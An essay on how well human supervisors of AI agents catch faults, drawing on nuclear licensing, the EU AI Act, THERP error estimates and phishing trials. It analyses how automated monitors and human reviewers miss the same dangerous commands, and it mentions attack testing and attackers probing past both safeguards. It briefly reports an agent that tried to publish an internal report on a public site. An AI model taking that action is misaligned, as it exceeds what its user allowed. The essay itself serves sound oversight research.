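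An applicant who fails more than one critical task fails the simulator test. If a crewmate corrects an applicant's mistake, the examiners still grade the applicant on what would have happened without the correction. If an applicant's unnecessary action puts the plant at risk, the examiners can add a critical task after the exercise and mark the applicant down for it.

Operators must keep proving their competence after they get a licence. The requalification rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires an annual performance test and a continuous series of training programmes, each no more than two years long. It lists 27 manoeuvres and failures to practise where they apply to the plant, including loss of coolant, loss of electrical power and a malfunction in an automatic control system. Operators must practise the first 12 every year and the others every two years. If an operator fails, the NRC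 may require more training before they return to licensed duties.

None of this reveals much about attention over a long, quiet shift. The NRC advises examiners not to leave long gaps between failures, because applicants "expect something to occur" and waiting may cause them undue stress. That is fair to the applicants, but it gives the examination the same weakness as a test in which half the items are faulty. A good result shows that an operator can handle an emergency, but not that they would notice the first sign of one during a night shift after months without trouble.

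### Testing the control room with its crews

Even a skilled operator may fail if the control room hides an important alarm. The NRC's guidance for reviewing control rooms, NUREG-0711, therefore calls for testing the operators and equipment together. The current version dates from 2012, and O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer to it for the detailed review procedures.

The review starts with something close to a checklist. The company confirms that the displays and controls provide what each task requires and follow guidelines on matters such as layout. Crews try to run the plant in a simulator only after the company has fixed any significant problems, and this last step is called integrated system validation.

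The NRC wants to see the exact scenarios beforehand, along with the measures that will determine whether the design passes. It rejects submissions that merely promise to work out a method later. A pass mark might come from an engineering calculation (such as how soon a crew must restore cooling), the performance of an existing control room, the record of many earlier ones, or expert judgement. Setting it in advance prevents a company from seeing the results and then choosing a standard that its design meets.

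The NRC also restricts who can take part. Members of the test team can't have worked on the design, although they can belong to the same company. The crews should resemble those who will run the plant, so they should be licensed operators rather than engineers or instructors, and the company can't pick its best ones. The operators train until their performance stops improving, but they don't practise the test scenarios. Few experiments with supervisors of AI meet standards close to these. Anthropic's study of approval prompts, for instance, used hired testers who weren't working on their own projects.

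The simulator has to match the planned control room's noise, lighting, and delay before a reading changes. It must also include displays that no scenario uses, because a neighbouring control can affect how people use the one they need. Similarly, a test of people who review an AI agent's work should include the other windows and messages that compete for their attention.

With few crews, random assignment could well give one of them all the easy scenarios, so the NRC tells companies to balance the assignments. Validation with so few crews is good at exposing a design that most crews can't use, but it can't show that mistakes will be rare. If eight crews attempt a scenario and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The NRC asks companies to leave a margin for this kind of uncertainty and to record how the test differed from real work, where pressure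 to keep producing electricity may conflict with safety.

When a design fails, the company has to change it, and the NRC generally expects the company to repeat whichever test revealed the problem. Changes to an existing plant may also require a new validation if they alter the operators' tasks or make them more demanding, though minor changes may not.

The same kind of trial can reveal problems with air traffic control tools before they enter service. In one such trial, Metzger and Parasuraman found that experienced controllers noticed fewer of the conflicts their computer aid had missed.

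The NRC sets its requirements for operators according to how much the plant's safety depends on them. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes a new rule for plants that don't rely on people for their core safety functions. According to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*, operators at these plants work under a general licence instead of individual licences. They still take examinations, and the NRC has written guidance on reviewing both the initial and repeat examinations.

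A company with an AI agent could reduce the burden on its supervisors in a similar way. If the agent cannot delete the customer database, the company only has to prove that this restriction works, which is usually easier than proving that a tired reviewer would stop a deletion.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine, but it has no equivalent of the simulator examination. Under Article 14, the company that develops the system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The oversight must suit the risks, the context and how independently the system acts.

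The provider must also enable supervisors "to remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, reports that this appears to be the first time an EU law has explicitly named a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to comply with either article. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a law amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

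One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the technical standards before their duties began. These standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into procedures companies can follow. Langer and colleagues reported that in 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were working on a "Trustworthiness Framework", and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, was still a committee draft. Without agreed standards, each company has to decide for itself what effective oversight means and may not find out until later whether a regulator agrees.

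### Who has to prevent over-reliance

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act makes the provider responsible for dealing with automation bias, though the provider controls only some of its causes. The Act follows EU product safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the product, so the provider must enable awareness of the bias. But the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. Even a provider that writes clear instructions and designs a good display can't stop an employer from giving each recruiter 300 applications a day.

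Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers have a duty too. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but it requires "necessary" training and support, and they find it plausible to read this requirement together with Article 14. Deployers would then have to raise awareness of the bias wherever they control its causes. A court might disagree, since the text doesn't state this duty explicitly.

They also worry that providers will think adding a warning to the manual is enough to meet the duty. Since Article 14 requires effective oversight, they argue that somebody has to find out whether the measures work. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues is a good reason to insist on this, because merely warning students that a diagnostic aid could fail had little effect, and a similar warning might satisfy a lenient reading of the Act.

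Proving that automation bias occurred would be difficult. If a recruiter rejects one good candidate on an AI system's advice, the recruiter may have had other reasons, so a single decision rarely proves bias. Repeating the whole process as an experiment after a complaint would probably be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would examine the working conditions and the records. A standard test for automation bias might help if it predicted how people behave at work, but psychologists still disagree about whether the best-known test of unconscious prejudice does that.

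A deployer that had tested its supervisors in advance, with planted faults and a normal workload, would have much better evidence. The results would support the deployer if the supervisors had caught most of the faults, and the person who complained if they had missed most of them.

Some systems may be exempt from Article 14. A provider can decide that a system in one of the listed fields poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No regulator checks this decision before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that a tool meant only to support a decision can end up determining it if people trust the tool too much. They suggest that providers should have to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

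Meeting the AI Act's requirements doesn't guarantee that a decision counts as human under data protection law. In a case about credit scores from the company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the automated score had been decisive for the loan decision, even though a person had the formal power to decide. So if a bank's staff simply follow the score, the bank may be making automated decisions, even if the staff are well trained.

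The two nuclear tests suggest a better division of work. A provider could validate its system with typical supervisors before selling it, as control room designers do, to find out whether people can supervise it at all. Each deployer could then test whether its own staff do so with its own workload. Articles 14 and 26 don't specify either test.

### Checklists or experiments

The checklist that Langer and colleagues compare with an experiment includes training, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button. An organisation could have all three and still have supervisors who miss nearly every fault. The auditor could add items such as a maximum shift length or particular skills, but there is no obvious place to stop. Langer and colleagues also fear that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that it did its best.

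Still, checklists are cheap, and they find some problems perfectly well. Nobody needs an experiment to discover that the stop button is missing.

Experiments measure what the Act is supposed to achieve, but they can take a lot of work. The NRC estimates that a nuclear plant spends an average of 2,250 hours preparing a licensing examination itself, more than a year's work for one person. If the NRC prepares the examination, the plant spends about 400 hours.

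Testing people who review an AI system's decisions could cost a lot less. Suppose a bank wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its loan reviewers as a group catch at least 90% of faulty recommendations. The smallest test that could show this has 29 planted faults, and the reviewers would have to catch them all. Even a group that catches 98% of faults would have only a 56% chance of passing. If 5% of the items are faulty and each review takes six minutes, the test needs 580 items and 58 hours of reviewing, and someone also has to prepare the faults and check the results. Repeating the test for four new versions of the model in a year would take 232 hours of reviewing alone. A bank with 50 reviewers could manage that easily, but a lender with two would lose nearly three weeks of work from each.

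Once a system is in use, testing takes less extra time because the sound items are real work that reviewers would do anyway. The 29 planted faults add only about three hours. Testing before launch is harder, but that is also when a serious weakness would be easiest to fix.

Small companies could rely partly on research done elsewhere. Langer and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to combine the results of many studies, since one experiment seldom settles questions such as which kind of explanation helps supervisors. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing every oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would demand anything so costly. They propose that standards refer to the latest research, and mention a checklist approved by psychologists as an alternative.

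A checklist based on research would improve on one taken straight from the text of Article 14. Instead of asking whether supervisors have been warned about over-reliance, an auditor could ask whether they have seen the system fail in each of the ways that matter. But like an experiment done in another workplace, the research may not apply to the operators being certified. The evidence for showing people failures comes largely from engineering students working with a simulated spacecraft, and it may not hold for loan officers.

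The worst cases are those in which a checklist gives a clear but wrong result, and running an experiment only when the checklist is unclear, as Langer and colleagues suggest, would miss them. It would be safer to choose the test according to the harm a missed fault could do. Any system whose supervisor is the last protection against serious injury should have an experimental test, even if its paperwork is perfect. For a system that suggests which job advertisements to show first, a checklist and a few planted faults are probably enough.

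### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Reactor crews train for failures that engineers know well. Their simulator follows the laws of physics, and the NRC forbids simulated events that would violate those laws, so examiners can judge whether a failure is realistic. No comparable model exists of how an AI agent goes wrong, so testers have to rely on past mistakes and guesses about new ones. Gaube and colleagues note that AI systems are opaque and probabilistic, that their performance can drift over time, and that greater independence may bring new kinds of anomaly.

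The supervisor's job is also different. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they do better than either would alone. The nuclear examination mostly tests taking over, usually after an alarm. Someone who reviews loan recommendations has to find errors without an alarm. A high pass rate among reactor operators therefore doesn't suggest that loan reviewers will do well.

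The greatest practical difficulty is how quickly AI models change. Preparation for a nuclear examination begins about 240 days before the date, and many AI models won't last much longer than that before they are replaced. Nuclear plants face a smaller version of this problem when they revise their procedures. They can "freeze" the procedures so that applicants train and take the examination on a single version, then provide extra training on anything that changes before the licences arrive. In one case, applicants had trained on emergency procedures that their plant had not yet adopted, and the NRC held back their licences until the plant adopted them.

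A hospital could follow this example by keeping its old AI model until its doctors had passed a test with the new one. The delay could prolong the use of a model with dangerous faults that the new one fixes, and the hospital could not wait if the provider withdrew the old version. Waiting seems reasonable for a system that reads scans, but few developers would accept it for a coding agent.

Another option is to retest supervisors only after major changes, as the NRC does with control rooms. But major changes are harder to identify in an AI system. A new model can appear on the same screen as the old one and make mistakes that are much harder to see. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted many more of a model's wrong answers after the model went through a round of training, although the evaluators' task hadn't changed. A deployer should therefore look at a sample of the new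 model's mistakes before deciding that an update is minor.

Other nuclear practices don't depend on stable equipment. A company can set the pass mark before it sees any results, keep the system's designers off the test team, and test ordinary staff instead of its best ones. It can also limit what a pass covers. A nuclear operator's licence applies to particular reactor units, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a separate procedure for adding another unit. A certificate for supervising an AI system should name the model version used in the test, and lapse when a substantially different version replaces it.

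## What the supervisor adds to the whole system

A safety claim about an AI agent concerns how much harm gets past all the safeguards, and the supervisor is often only one of them. Suppose an automated check examines each action and a person then reviews whatever it allows. The rate at which dangerous actions get through is the share of actions that are dangerous, times the share of those that the check misses, times the share of the check's misses that the person also misses.

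The supervisor makes a difference only when the check has already failed, and a fault that gets past the check may also be hard for a person to see. The supervisor's overall hit rate may therefore be too high to use as the last number. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have worked on the same problem since the 1970s.

### Error rates for people who check

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will make mistakes in a particular job, so that engineers can include those mistakes along with broken pumps and stuck valves when they calculate the risk of an accident. The analyst splits the job into steps, gives each step an error probability and adjusts that probability for conditions such as stress. The analyst then works out how often a mistake would go uncorrected and make the system fail.

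THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is one of the most widely used methods for predicting human error. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) estimates how often a person checking someone else's work will miss an error.

| Kind of check | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a written procedure | 10% |
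| Routine check without one | 20% |
| Special one-off check | 5% |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Second person to check the same routine work | 50% |

These figures rest largely on judgement, and the range given for the first is 5% to 50%. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from factory inspection and from their own experience of weapons production. Factory inspectors found 30% to 90% of defects. They tended to do worst when no more than 1% of items were defective, when they inspected by eye alone, and when there were several kinds of defect to find. Someone who approves an agent's commands works under all of these conditions, so 10% would be a poor estimate of how often that person misses a dangerous one. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

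The estimates also assume that the check takes place. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an inspector had to watch an assembler tighten a part with a torque wrench. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct setting independently and then read the meter on the wrench. Instead, he asked the assembler what the setting should be. The assembler then tightened the part while looking back at the inspector rather than at the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that this inspector caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

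### Checks that fail together

Dependence is the tendency of two checks to miss the same faults. Swain and Guttmann cite an experiment at an electronics plant in which a first inspection found 45% of the defects and a second found only about 15% more. If the second inspection had found 45% of the remaining defects, it would have added about 25%. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so repeated checks in ordinary work may add even less. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to give no credit for a third checker of a routine task.

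THERP has five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the share of errors that the second check would miss if it were independent of the first.

| Dependence | Errors missed after the first check has failed | If N is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Low dependence moves the miss rate 5% of the way from N to certain failure, moderate dependence about 14% of the way, and high dependence halfway. The analyst chooses the level by judging how closely the two tasks relate in time, place and purpose, and how alike the people are in training and status. Two reviewers who took the same course and read the same summary by the agent would probably be rated as having high dependence. Swain and Guttmann call full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual".

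*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) applies the formulas to an example in which reactor operators respond to a small coolant leak. One step is to read the pressure from a chart recorder. The basic error rate is 0.6%, which Bell and Swain multiply by five for stress, giving 3%. A second operator in the room spends much of the time on the telephone, so they assume high dependence. That operator would miss 51.5% of the errors, leaving about 1.5% of readings wrong and uncorrected. Assuming independence would have given 0.09%, about 17 times lower.

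Analysts often replace the formulas with rounded values of 5%, 15% and 50%, but Bell and Swain allow this only when the basic error rate is 1% or less. This restriction matters because supervisors of AI can have much higher error rates. If the approval testers had high dependence on an automated check, they would miss 93% of what the check missed, according to the formula. Using the rounded value would reduce that figure to 50%, making them look far better as a second check than they were on their own.

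The percentages behind the formulas are also uncertain. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values and preferred real data wherever it existed. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) report that the percentages never had a documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates from students who operated a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, always above THERP's figure for the moderate level.

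Each of these estimates is based on only one or two occasions when a student failed both actions. Yang and Park also assumed that a student would normally fail an action once in 1,000 attempts, although students failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. That assumption could greatly exaggerate dependence. If students fail one action in five regardless of what happened before, the calculation gives about 20% dependence when there is none.

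### Predictions and real crews

Researchers have compared human reliability predictions with the performance of real nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarises the project, which involved organisations from ten countries. Teams of analysts used various methods, several based on THERP, to predict how crews would cope with emergencies such as a burst tube in a steam generator or a complete loss of feedwater. The researchers then compared the predicted error rates with the crews' results, and the difficulties the analysts expected with those the crews had.

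The report lists both strengths and weaknesses for every method, and recommends improvements to the methods, the guidance and how analysts apply them. This is a good reason not to treat a handbook figure as a measurement.

The study had only 14 licensed crews, too few to confirm very low error rates. Its results also apply mainly to control-room actions, so they don't validate error rates for people who review code or approve an agent's commands.

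### A person and an automated check together

Anthropic measured how a person and an automated check each responded to the same dangerous commands, so the dependence between their responses can be calculated directly. The table below is based on the published counts.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
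| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone blocked 89.0% of the commands. Adding the commands that only the testers refused raises the figure to 89.6%. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands but only six of the 116 that the check had missed, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

In THERP's terms, this is about 62% dependence, somewhat above the high level. The commands that the check missed probably also looked less alarming to people. If the testers had all been clicking at random, they would have refused about the same share of the check's misses as of everything else. Some of them must have been reading, but most of these readers seem to have missed the same commands as the check.

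The calculation treats the 116 misses as separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if the misses came from only a few commands shown to many testers, the 5.2% is less certain than it looks.

To see what this would mean for a safety claim, suppose purely for illustration that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and that the experiment's results would hold at work.

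| What the claim assumes about the person | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| No person reviews the actions | 1 in 91,000 |
| Catches 5.2% of the check's misses, as measured | 1 in 96,000 |
| Catches 13.6% of them, the testers' overall rate | 1 in 105,000 |
| Catches 90% of them | 1 in 910,000 |

A company that used the handbook's 90% for a routine checker would therefore report a risk nearly ten times lower than the measured figures support. Using the testers' overall hit rate would be a much smaller error, because the testers added little in either case.

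Even the 5.2% may be too high for people who actually work behind an automated check. The check would remove most of the dangerous commands before anyone saw them, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. People who knew about the check might also rely on it. The testers' hit rate already fell during long sessions, while the check's stayed the same.

Adding a weak supervisor can also make a system less safe if it makes the company less careful elsewhere. Swain and Guttmann reject the idea that workers become so careless when someone checks their work that the checker does more harm than good. They are surely right about a checker who catches 90% of errors, because the worker would have to make ten times as many mistakes to cancel the benefit. But the benefit of a supervisor who catches 5.2% would disappear if the company, knowing a person would also be looking, accepted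 an automated check that missed 11.7% of dangerous commands instead of 11.0%.

### Replacing, reserving or redesigning the role

Anthropic's answer is to let the automated check handle most commands. On the illustrative figures, people would have to read about 1.75 million actions to stop one dangerous action that the check missed. At eight seconds each, as in Yan's experiment, this would take one person about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of work. That cost would be hard to justify when the same money could pay for a better check.

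Anthropic has some evidence that checks can improve quickly. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed in a separate set that Anthropic never saw, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

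The argument for replacement is weaker when a mistake could do serious harm, because the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the main experiment. The check also runs for a very large number of users, so a single weakness can affect all of them at once. Anthropic keeps people involved in high-stakes changes, and its check hands control back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

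Another approach is to use people only for a few important decisions, so that they have more time for each one and the work feels less routine. The handbook supports this to some extent, since it assumes that someone doing a special one-off check misses half as many errors as someone doing a routine check with a written procedure. The difference is Swain and Guttmann's judgement, based on their reasoning that an unusual request makes people more alert.

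Choosing which decisions people should see is difficult. If the automated check forwards only the actions it flags as suspicious, nobody will see the ones it wrongly classifies as safe. It would be better to choose by consequence, so that a person reviews any action that would delete customer records or send data outside the company, even if the check classifies it as harmless. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and asked the user what to do. A rule that sent every such publication to a person would have had the same result even if the check had not flagged it.

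This approach stops working if the list of important decisions keeps growing. Each new item may be reasonable, but a person who has to approve 200 important actions a day is back to routine checking.

A third possibility is to redesign the supervisor's task and test again. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. On this view, a low hit rate partly reflects the job's design, so the employer should try to improve the job before giving up on the supervisor.

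Bell and Swain's example, calculated from handbook figures, suggests how much a better display could reduce errors. Adding a second operator cut the rate of uncorrected errors in reading the pressure from 3% to about 1.5%. Replacing the chart recorder with a digital meter cut it to about 0.25%. The digital meter and a clearer graph together reduced the estimated chance that the whole procedure would fail from 7.3% to 4.2%. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since people stopped more unsafe requests when they could see a full log of the agent's steps.

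Redesign has limits too. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time supervision may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, because their combined behaviour is hard to interpret. A redesign can also raise the supervisor's hit rate without making the system safer, if the additional dangerous commands people recognise are ones that the check already blocks.

The new test should therefore concentrate on faults that the check misses. A company could run a large set of planted faults through the check, then show its supervisors only the ones that got through, mixed with sound items. This would directly measure what the supervisors add. Anthropic's experiment had only 116 such cases among 1,053, which is why its estimate is so imprecise.

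A company can use different approaches for different tasks. The evidence favours the automated check for routine commands, where people added almost nothing. The case for keeping a person in a redesigned role is better for rare and irreversible actions, but the company should show that the person catches faults the check misses before relying on that person in a safety claim.

### What an average rate hides

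The 89.6% applies to one set of clearly dangerous commands, and a new model may cause harm in ways that the set doesn't cover. People often miss unfamiliar faults too, as shown by the participants who missed silent defects in code. They might still have an advantage with such faults, because they can notice that something is odd without having a rule for it.

The six commands that only the testers stopped could also matter more than you'd expect from their number. If they were all of a kind that the check always misses, removing the person would leave no safeguard against that kind of danger. The loss would be small if they were scattered at random, but Anthropic hasn't said what they were.

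Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem for this sort of calculation. Bell and Swain leave sabotage out of their analysis and assume that everyone at the plant acts in what they believe to be its best interests. An attacker can try many commands until one gets past both the check and the person, then use that one repeatedly. The average miss rate is little help in predicting how often that command would succeed.

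Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to test attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as web pages. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the automated check on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average without the check, so there were very few successful attacks for the check to prevent. Trajectory Labs also used attacks optimised against an older model, so the result doesn't show how well the check would work against an attacker who had studied it.

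A human supervisor may also add value that hit rates don't measure, because someone has to answer for what the system does. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a pillar of accountability as well as safety. Someone who is refused a loan may reasonably want a person to explain the decision and have the power to change it, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the machine.

But putting a name on every approval doesn't achieve this. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. When they applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that having two official supervisors could make it unclear who was responsible.

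Accountability also doesn't require the responsible person to approve each action. A company could make a named manager responsible for the automated check, give them the authority to change its rules or switch the agent off, and send them regular reports of what the check missed. That manager would have more control over the harm than a developer who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day, and would be fairer to blame when something went wrong.

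## Effects of testing on the people tested

Managers who get regular reports of what supervisors missed usually show the supervisors their mistakes and hope that they learn. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets improve detection, but probably because they make targets seem more common. The best evidence on whether people learn from failing a test comes from simulated phishing.

### Training people who fail a phishing test

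A phishing email tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a malicious file. Many employers send harmless imitations to their staff, and anyone who falls for one sees a web page that explains the mistake. Spotting phishing emails resembles supervising an AI system in some ways, because people have to notice a rare dangerous item among many harmless ones while busy with something else.

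*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month trial in which 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for one, for instance by entering a password. That half fell for 2,730 emails (about 4.6% of those they received), while the half without training fell for 2,155 (about 3.7%).

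A follow-up survey suggested a reason. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the security department had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

Training helped slightly in a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports on 19,789 employees who received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Those in the control group saw only an error page if they clicked. The groups with training failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group.

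The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. An employer could therefore appear to cut its failure rate sharply just by sending emails that were easier to spot. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) reports that successful attacks halved within six months among more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations that combined training with repeated simulations. Such a fall is good evidence for training only if untrained people who received the same emails improved less.

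The benefit at UC San Diego Health was small partly because few people studied the lesson. People closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the version, and completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because people who finished a lesson without interactive questions did no better than those who abandoned it.

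Reminding people that they failed a test may matter more than the training they get afterward. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland received three fake emails over six weeks. Some of those who failed saw a training page. Others got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Nobody told the control group when they failed. Among people who fell for at least one email, 10 of 127 in the control group fell for all three, compared with 1 of 151 who saw the training page and 2 of 136 who got the warning.

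Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder. That seems likely, but the warning also contained a threat, so some people may have been careful because their manager was watching. A box of chocolates as a reward for reporting fake emails made no measurable difference.

The two Lain trials may not conflict. In the second, the next email usually came within a few weeks, while the reminder was still fresh. In the first, the gap averaged closer to two months, and the reminder's effect could have worn off by then.

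Failing a test may make some people more likely to fail the next one. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees. Of the people who clicked in one round, 20% clicked again in the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Much of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that people learn that clicking has no consequences, but everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so the data can't show whether the click or the lesson was responsible. Lessons that explained how to report an email, or how attackers exploit emotions, largely eliminated the increase.

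When an employer plants faults in an AI agent's work, a short lesson after each miss is unlikely to raise the hit rate much. Frequent planting might still work as a reminder, since a reviewer could see a planted fault every day instead of once a month. Showing the lesson to every reviewer would also help. Phishing tests teach only the people who fail. At UC San Diego Health, a median of 10% of staff failed each round, but 56% had failed at least once by the end.

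### What made cheating attractive

In 2014, the US Air Force found that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing test answers by text message. The officers took three written tests a month on subjects such as launch codes. Investigators found the answers on officers' phones while looking into possible drug offences. According to the US Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), the investigation grew to include 100 officers, and the Air Force cleared nine of them. The rest had cheated or had known about the cheating and kept quiet. The base had about 200 launch officers.

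The pass mark was 90%, and the general in charge said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. When 472 missile officers who weren't under suspicion retook the exam, 95.6% passed, a normal rate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. But commanders sometimes decided whom to promote by the scores alone, so officers felt they had to get 100%. An officer at another base told Michigan Public (2014) that he had heard a score of 90% would make him "a D student".

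Even an excellent officer couldn't meet that standard for long without cheating. Each test had about 30 questions, so someone who knew 98% of the answers would get a perfect score on all three tests in only about one month in six.

Pressure can't be the only cause, because the Air Force found pressure at every missile base but cheating at just one. At the other bases, though, it looked for cheating mainly by asking people. The general blamed four officers at the centre of the ring. Their colleagues may also have seen sharing answers as a kindness. According to the investigation report, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, leaders had demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" ways of helping crew members who might fall short.

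The Air Force made the tests pass-fail, so that an officer gained nothing by scoring 100% instead of 90%. Its chief of staff said in the Washington Examiner's *Air Force changed testing program to resolve cheaters’ concerns* (2014) that crew members had feared looking unfit for other jobs if they missed a single question. Promotion came to depend more on performance in a simulator. Simulator exercises are closer to the real job and harder to cheat on by text message, but tying promotion to them gives officers a reason to find out the exercises in advance.

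In June 2003, guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which makes parts for nuclear weapons, defended the site against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site's manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had seen the simulations the day before the mock attacks, and called the results "tainted".

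Current and former guards told the inspectors that similar things had happened since the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would target, and had replaced weaker guards with better ones. Some guards had allegedly put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered simulated gunshots, so that they couldn't be counted as killed. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and two employees named by witnesses denied taking part.

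The inspector general didn't give a motive, but the company that employed the guards had a reason to want good results, because part of its pay depended on an evaluation of its performance. It also helped plan the tests, which gave it access to the answers. Each live test cost $50,000 to $85,000, so repeating a suspicious one was expensive.

Early access to a test can be enough to spoil it. In 2012, after a security breach at the same site, the government emailed the site's main contractor a written test for the guards. The test reached the guards' supervisors, who treated it as a "training aid", according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. They said they hadn't noticed that its heading described it as a test key. The inspector general doubted that they had meant no harm but couldn't prove otherwise.

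Planted faults in an AI agent's work would be just as easy to leak. One reviewer could warn the others in a team chat, perhaps only to save them time. If reviewers catch a particular fault much more often after its first day, they have probably been talking. The Y-12 manager caught the problem by comparing the result with a prediction, which is worth doing here too. Testers usually investigate bad scores, but a score much better than expected deserves the same attention.

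### Consent to being tested

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, would accept deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes). The researchers sent the patches without asking permission, and later said they had stopped them before any could enter the kernel.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when maintainers suspected that new patches from the same research group were another experiment. The group denied this. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the community didn't want researchers to experiment on it. He banned the university from contributing, and maintainers had to re-review hundreds of its earlier patches.

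The researchers apologised in an open letter and withdrew their paper. They explained that they hadn't asked for permission because asking would have put the maintainers on the lookout for bad patches. They now accepted that they had been wrong to study the community and waste its time without its permission.

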